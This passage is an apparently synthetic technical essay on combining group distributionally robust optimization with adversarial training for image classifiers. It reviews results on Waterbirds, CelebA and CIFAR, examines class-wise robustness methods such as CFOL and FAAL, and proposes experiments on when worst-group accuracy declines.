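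Their CelebA experiment gives similar evidence. A network did better on the worst group when trained on a balanced set with more than 150,000 fewer images. Adversarial training, however, improved when half a million ordinary images were added. A general shortage of data cannot explain both results, though a shortage of minority examples could still contribute to group-robust collapse.

Pseudo-labelling is also riskier for rare groups, because the network that supplies the labels may make the errors that group DRO is meant to correct. Suppose it labels 10,000 new bird images, mixed in the same proportions as Waterbirds. About 117 would be waterbirds on land. If the network classified 60% of them correctly, as ERM did for its worst group, it would label about 70 as waterbirds. If it also misclassified 1% of the 7,300 landbirds on land as waterbirds, it would add 73 landbirds to the group. About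 half of the new images labelled as waterbirds on land would be landbirds, and group DRO would give them all extra weight.

To help, augmentation would have to break the link between label and background. A random crop usually keeps a bird on the same background, so it produces more versions of the 56 rare images of waterbirds on land but no new combinations of bird and background. Placing waterbirds from other photographs on land would add much more information. A generator could do this only if it had learned to separate birds from backgrounds, which would be difficult to learn from the Waterbirds dataset alone.

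Pretraining also adds data, but it prevents neither failure. The group DRO networks that collapsed were pretrained, and Rice and colleagues' ImageNet models started out robust but lost robustness in further training. Pretraining may still reduce the number of rare examples a network needs, because the network starts with useful features.

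## What happens when a network is trained for both kinds of robustness?

Training for both kinds of robustness can greatly raise the worst group's accuracy under attack. Researchers know much less about whether robust overfitting and group-robust collapse occur together, because most published results come from networks whose training was stopped early. Most of these studies also use classes as groups, and a class such as "cat" differs in important ways from a group such as waterbirds on land.

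### Combining group DRO with attacks

Chiu and Ma (2022), in *Learning Representations Robust to Group Shifts and Adversarial Examples*, combine the two objectives by placing one maximum inside the other:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\; \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\; \ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta), y_i)$$

The attacker perturbs every image, and training minimizes the loss of whichever group does worst under attack. Each step of their algorithm, adversarial group DRO, has four parts:

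1. Pick a group $g$ at random and draw a batch of images from it.
2. Perturb the images with PGD, but multiply the size of each move by the group's current weight $q_g$.
3. Update the group weights as in group DRO, multiplying $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q L)$ before rescaling. Here $L$ is the loss on the perturbed batch and $\eta_q$ a constant.
4. Take a gradient step on the parameters, multiplied by the new $q_g$.

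The objective does not require the group weight in the second part, since an image's worst perturbation doesn't depend on its group's weight. Including it weakens the attack on easy groups. In the main experiments, the attack made five moves of 0.01 with a budget of 2/255, or about 0.008. If the code follows the written algorithm, the attack can use the whole budget only on groups with a weight of at least about 0.16.

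Chiu and Ma tested the algorithm on Waterbirds and CelebA with a pretrained ResNet50, and on CIFAR-10 with the ten classes as groups. The table shows test accuracy on CelebA in per cent.

| Training method | Average | Average, attacked | Worst group | Worst group, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.8 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 1.6 |
| Adversarial training | 96.0 | 95.1 | 73.0 | 37.7 |
| Group DRO | 94.8 | 36.1 | 86.6 | 5.5 |
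| Both, same attack for all groups | 95.2 | 95.3 | 86.6 | 83.3 |
| Both, attack scaled by group weight | 95.2 | 93.5 | 86.6 | 83.8 |

Neither component can replace the other. Adversarial training alone barely improved the worst group's accuracy on unattacked images, and group DRO alone left that group's accuracy under attack very low. Together they raised the group's accuracy under attack by about 82 points, twice the sum of their separate gains.

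Scaling the attack by group weight added only 0.5 points here, 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and 3.7 on Waterbirds. These gains may be noise. The paper lists group DRO without adversarial training under both types of attack, although the type should not affect how it trains. Its worst-group accuracy on unattacked CelebA images is 86.6% in one row and 90.8% in the other, a larger difference than any of the gains.

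Other results are harder to trust. On Waterbirds, adversarial training has an attacked accuracy of 38.3% on average and 55.5% on the worst group, but a network's worst-group accuracy can't exceed its average on the same test set. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, its average attacked accuracy is 79.2%, far above the 50% or so that similar networks usually reach, so the attack was probably weak. Chiu and Ma also report that their algorithm ran less than 1% slower than ERM, although five attack steps should require several times as much computation.

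They chose every checkpoint by its robustness on validation data, so the experiments show what the combination can achieve but not what happens later in training. The perturbation budget of 2/255 is also small, so robust overfitting might have been mild.

### Why attacks widen the gap between classes

There is more evidence on adversarial training judged by its worst class. Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023), in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy on unattacked test images was 82% on average and 63% for the worst class. Under attack, the figures were 51% and 23.5%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack was 0% for the worst class.

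Robust accuracy differs more between classes than accuracy on unperturbed images does, because it also depends on how far images lie from the decision boundary. Suppose a network correctly classifies 95% of ships and 90% of cats, but an attacker can push 15% of all ships and 50% of all cats across the boundary. Robust accuracy is then 80% for ships and 40% for cats, so the gap between the classes grows from 5 points to 40.

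Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, found that attacks mostly make a network mistake an image for a similar class, such as a cat for a dog, and almost never a dog for a truck. When they used a stronger attack on one robust network, its accuracy fell by 24.9 points for deer but only 3.6 for horses. Worst-class accuracy is therefore especially sensitive to the choice of attack. Switching to AutoAttack lowered the average accuracy of Pethick and colleagues' network by 5 points, but reduced its worst-class accuracy by almost half, to 12.6%.

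It is less clear whether adversarial training creates these differences or only reveals them. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports that adversarial training raised ordinary error much more for cats and dogs than for cars and ships, and reduced robust error less for cats and dogs. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the problem to the training perturbations, because ordinarily trained networks do about equally well on all classes. But that comparison uses unattacked images. When Pethick and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained network, its accuracy also varied widely between classes, so at least part of the difference seems to come from the data.

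### Does the worst class decline first?

There is little direct evidence on whether worst-class robustness falls earlier or further than average robustness. The most useful comparison is between two ways of stopping standard adversarial training. When Pethick and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best average robust accuracy on held-out images, test accuracy under attack was 51.4% on average and 23.5% for the worst class. When they chose by worst-class accuracy, the figures were 49.1% and 28.6%.

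The two measures therefore seem to peak at different checkpoints, but the results don't show which peak comes first. Worst-class accuracy is also noisier, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points over three runs, compared with 0.3 for the average.

Pethick and colleagues' plots of accuracy by class end at the chosen checkpoint, so they leave out the late decline. Tian and colleagues found that the gap between classes on ImageNet widened during training, eventually reaching 80 points. But a gap can widen because easy classes improve, even if the hardest class doesn't get worse.

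Two explanations of robust overfitting suggest different answers. Wang and colleagues found that confusion between pairs of classes became more symmetric as robust overfitting got worse, including when the learning rate fell gradually. Suppose the network at first mistakes 30% of attacked cat images for dogs and 10% of attacked dog images for cats, and the second figure then rises to 25%. Average accuracy falls, but only because the network gets worse on dogs, the stronger class.

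Wei and colleagues instead emphasize the loss of features that classes share. They examined images that the best checkpoint classified correctly under attack but the last one misclassified. The last checkpoint focused on details such as a deer's antlers or a horse's mane instead of the whole animal. If losing shared features causes the decline, classes that closely resemble others might decline most, and these are often already the weakest.

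Any comparison of worst-class robust accuracy has to account for the fall in average robust accuracy. If every class loses 8 points, worst-class accuracy also falls by 8 points without any separate group failure. Only a larger fall would suggest that something else also affects the worst class.

### Giving hard classes more weight

Pethick and colleagues' method, class focused online learning (CFOL), trains more often on classes with high loss under attack. With $k$ classes, it draws class $y$ with probability

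$$p_y = \frac{\gamma}{k} + (1-\gamma)\,q_y$$

where $q_y$ is a learned weight that grows with the class's loss. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and ten classes, every class keeps a probability of at least 5%. On CIFAR-10, CFOL raised worst-class robust accuracy from 23.5% to 32.0% and lowered the average from 51.4% to 50.1%. A version that weights the gradients instead, using the same update as Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO, reached 31.0%.

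Better stopping accounts for more than half of that gain, since choosing the checkpoint by worst-class accuracy alone raised standard adversarial training to 28.6%. Choosing CFOL's checkpoint the same way made little difference, giving 32.6%.

Giving individual hard images more weight worked much less well, with a worst-class accuracy of 23.7%. This is consistent with *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), which concludes that fitting hard perturbed images causes robust overfitting. Methods that favour hard classes also favour many hard images, so they could worsen robust overfitting over a long training run.

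Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, set the class weights by held-out loss instead of training loss. After each epoch, the weight of class $k$ is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\eta \sum_{t} L_k^{\text{val}}(t)\Big)$$

where $L_k^{\text{val}}(t)$ is the class's held-out loss in epoch $t$. With $\eta = 0.1$, a class whose loss is 0.5 higher than another's for 50 epochs ends up with about 12 times its weight. These weights keep responding to poor performance on new images even after training losses have disappeared. But if the kernel theory applied, they would still not change the final solution once the network had fitted all its perturbed images, provided every weight settled at a positive value.

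Zhang and colleagues choose the least favourable class weights for each batch, but limit how far the weights can move from equal. With their usual limit and ten classes, one class can receive about half the total weight. They cite group DRO's failure without strong regularization as a reason for this limit. The limit may keep training from neglecting the other classes, but it does not address the fact that even moderate weights lose their effect once the network interpolates the training data.

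Class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training (CFA), a method from 2023, adjusts the attack budget and regularization for each class. It also uses fairness-aware weight averaging, which adds a checkpoint to the average only if its worst-class robustness on held-out images is above a threshold. The table shows Zhang and colleagues' comparison of these methods on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack. FAAL is their own method. All the networks are small ResNets, and the figures are the best results from each run.

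| Method | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 47.4 | 12.9 |
| TRADES | 49.1 | 20.7 |
| CFA | 50.1 | 24.4 |
| CFA with TRADES | 50.1 | 26.5 |
| WAT with TRADES | 46.2 | 30.7 |
| FAAL | 49.1 | 33.7 |

Averaging may account for some of these gains, because both CFA and FAAL use it and it can raise robust accuracy by itself. Isolating the effect of CFA's threshold would require comparing CFA's average with an ordinary average of checkpoints from the same run.

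The threshold is also worth testing with group DRO. Leaving out checkpoints with poor worst-group accuracy could automatically give early checkpoints the weight they should have under the linear model of averaging, though this would require group labels for held-out data.

FAAL can also repair a network after training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an adversarially trained Wide ResNet for two epochs, which raised worst-class robust accuracy from 24.4% to 35.7% and lowered the average from 52.5% to 50.8%. The quick improvement suggests that the network already had many of the features it needed, as Izmailov and colleagues found for group DRO. But the fine-tuning changed the whole network, not just its final layer.

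Adding adversarial weight perturbation, a remedy for robust overfitting, further raised worst-class accuracy to 36.9% and restored the average to 52.5%. Two epochs leave little time for overfitting, so it may help the worst class for some other reason.

More recent methods differ mainly in how they set the weights. *DAFA* (2024) moves weight from an easy class to a similar but harder one. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) criticizes earlier weighting rules for their weak theoretical basis and derives the weights from distributionally robust optimization. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) uses softened labels from a teacher to reduce the differences between classes.

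Gains on datasets with many classes are hard to interpret. On CIFAR-100, FAAL with TRADES raised worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack from 1% to 3%, but each class has only 100 test images, so this is a difference of two images.

### Classes and groups with misleading attributes

Success with class weights on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence about Waterbirds. The memorization account of group-robust collapse depends on a small minority of examples whose labels contradict a misleading feature. CIFAR-10's worst class isn't such a minority, since every class has 5,000 training images. Cats are hard to classify because they resemble other animals, whereas waterbirds on land are hard because their background suggests the wrong label.

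The difference is not absolute. Tian and colleagues report that changing the background of test images can make the most vulnerable class more robust, so misleading backgrounds may also contribute to class differences. Pethick and colleagues also tested CFOL on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, in which the largest class had 5,000 images and the smallest 500, though this version still had no attribute designed to mislead the network. CFOL raised worst-class robust accuracy from 21.4% to between 22.2% and 25.9%, depending on the variant, a smaller gain than on balanced data.

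### What a single run could reveal

A better experiment would train networks on Waterbirds or CelebA with ERM, group DRO, adversarial training and adversarial group DRO, all without early stopping. After every epoch, it would record accuracy for each of the four groups on training and test images, with and without an attack. At least one budget should be large enough to cause clear robust overfitting. *GF-Score* (2026) assesses the robustness of each class without running attacks, which could reduce the compute needed for frequent measurements if the method also worked for groups.

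The timing of the decline in worst-group accuracy would help distinguish two explanations for the collapse. Adversarial group DRO can fit every original training image and still have a high loss on perturbed ones, so its group weights should affect training for longer than those of ordinary group DRO. If worst-group accuracy stayed high until the network also fitted the perturbed images, that would suggest the collapse happens because the weights lose their effect. If it fell as soon as the network fitted the originals, memorization of the rare images would be a likelier cause.

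A cut in the learning rate could make both measures fall at the same epoch even if the two failures have separate causes. Another test would be to remove a suspected cause of only one failure, such as the imbalance between groups. Cutting every CelebA group to 1,387 images should largely prevent the group-robust decline. If robust accuracy still fell late in training, group imbalance could not be the cause of both declines. The comparison would need a second network trained on a random subset of the same total size, because having fewer images could itself make robust overfitting worse.

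Small test groups limit how precisely such an experiment could locate a decline. CelebA has only 180 test images of blond men, so an attacked accuracy of 84% has a standard error of nearly 3 points. Waterbirds has 642 test images of waterbirds on land, so the standard error at the same accuracy is about 1.5 points.
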